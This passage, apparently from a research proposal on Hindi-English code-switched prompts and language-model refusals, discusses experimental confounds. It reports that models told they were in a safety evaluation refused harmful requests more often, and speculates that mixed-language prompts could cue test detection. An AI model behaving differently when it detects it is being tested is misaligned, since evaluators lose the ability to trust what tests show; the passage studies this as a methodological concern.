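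The design also cannot distinguish Myers-Scotton's account from MacSwan's, because the language of the main verb still changes with the rest of the grammar. Switching only the verb would distinguish them, but hardly any bilinguals would accept the resulting sentences.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. When Garg and colleagues told four models that they were taking part in a safety evaluation, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 13.8 percentage points. The rise was larger in the five Indian languages (14.4 points) than in English (10.6), and it brought refusals in those languages level with English. If a model detected that it was being tested, the gap between Hindi and English that the experiment depends on could disappear.

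English grammar with Hindi nouns is unusual enough that a model might treat the prompt as a test, though nobody has shown that mixed prompts have this effect. The model would then refuse that version more often, which would lower the reversal contrast and could be mistaken for support for Prediction 2. The benign twins would reveal only part of this effect, because the cue raised refusals of benign requests by 3.9 points, far less than it raised refusals of harmful ones.
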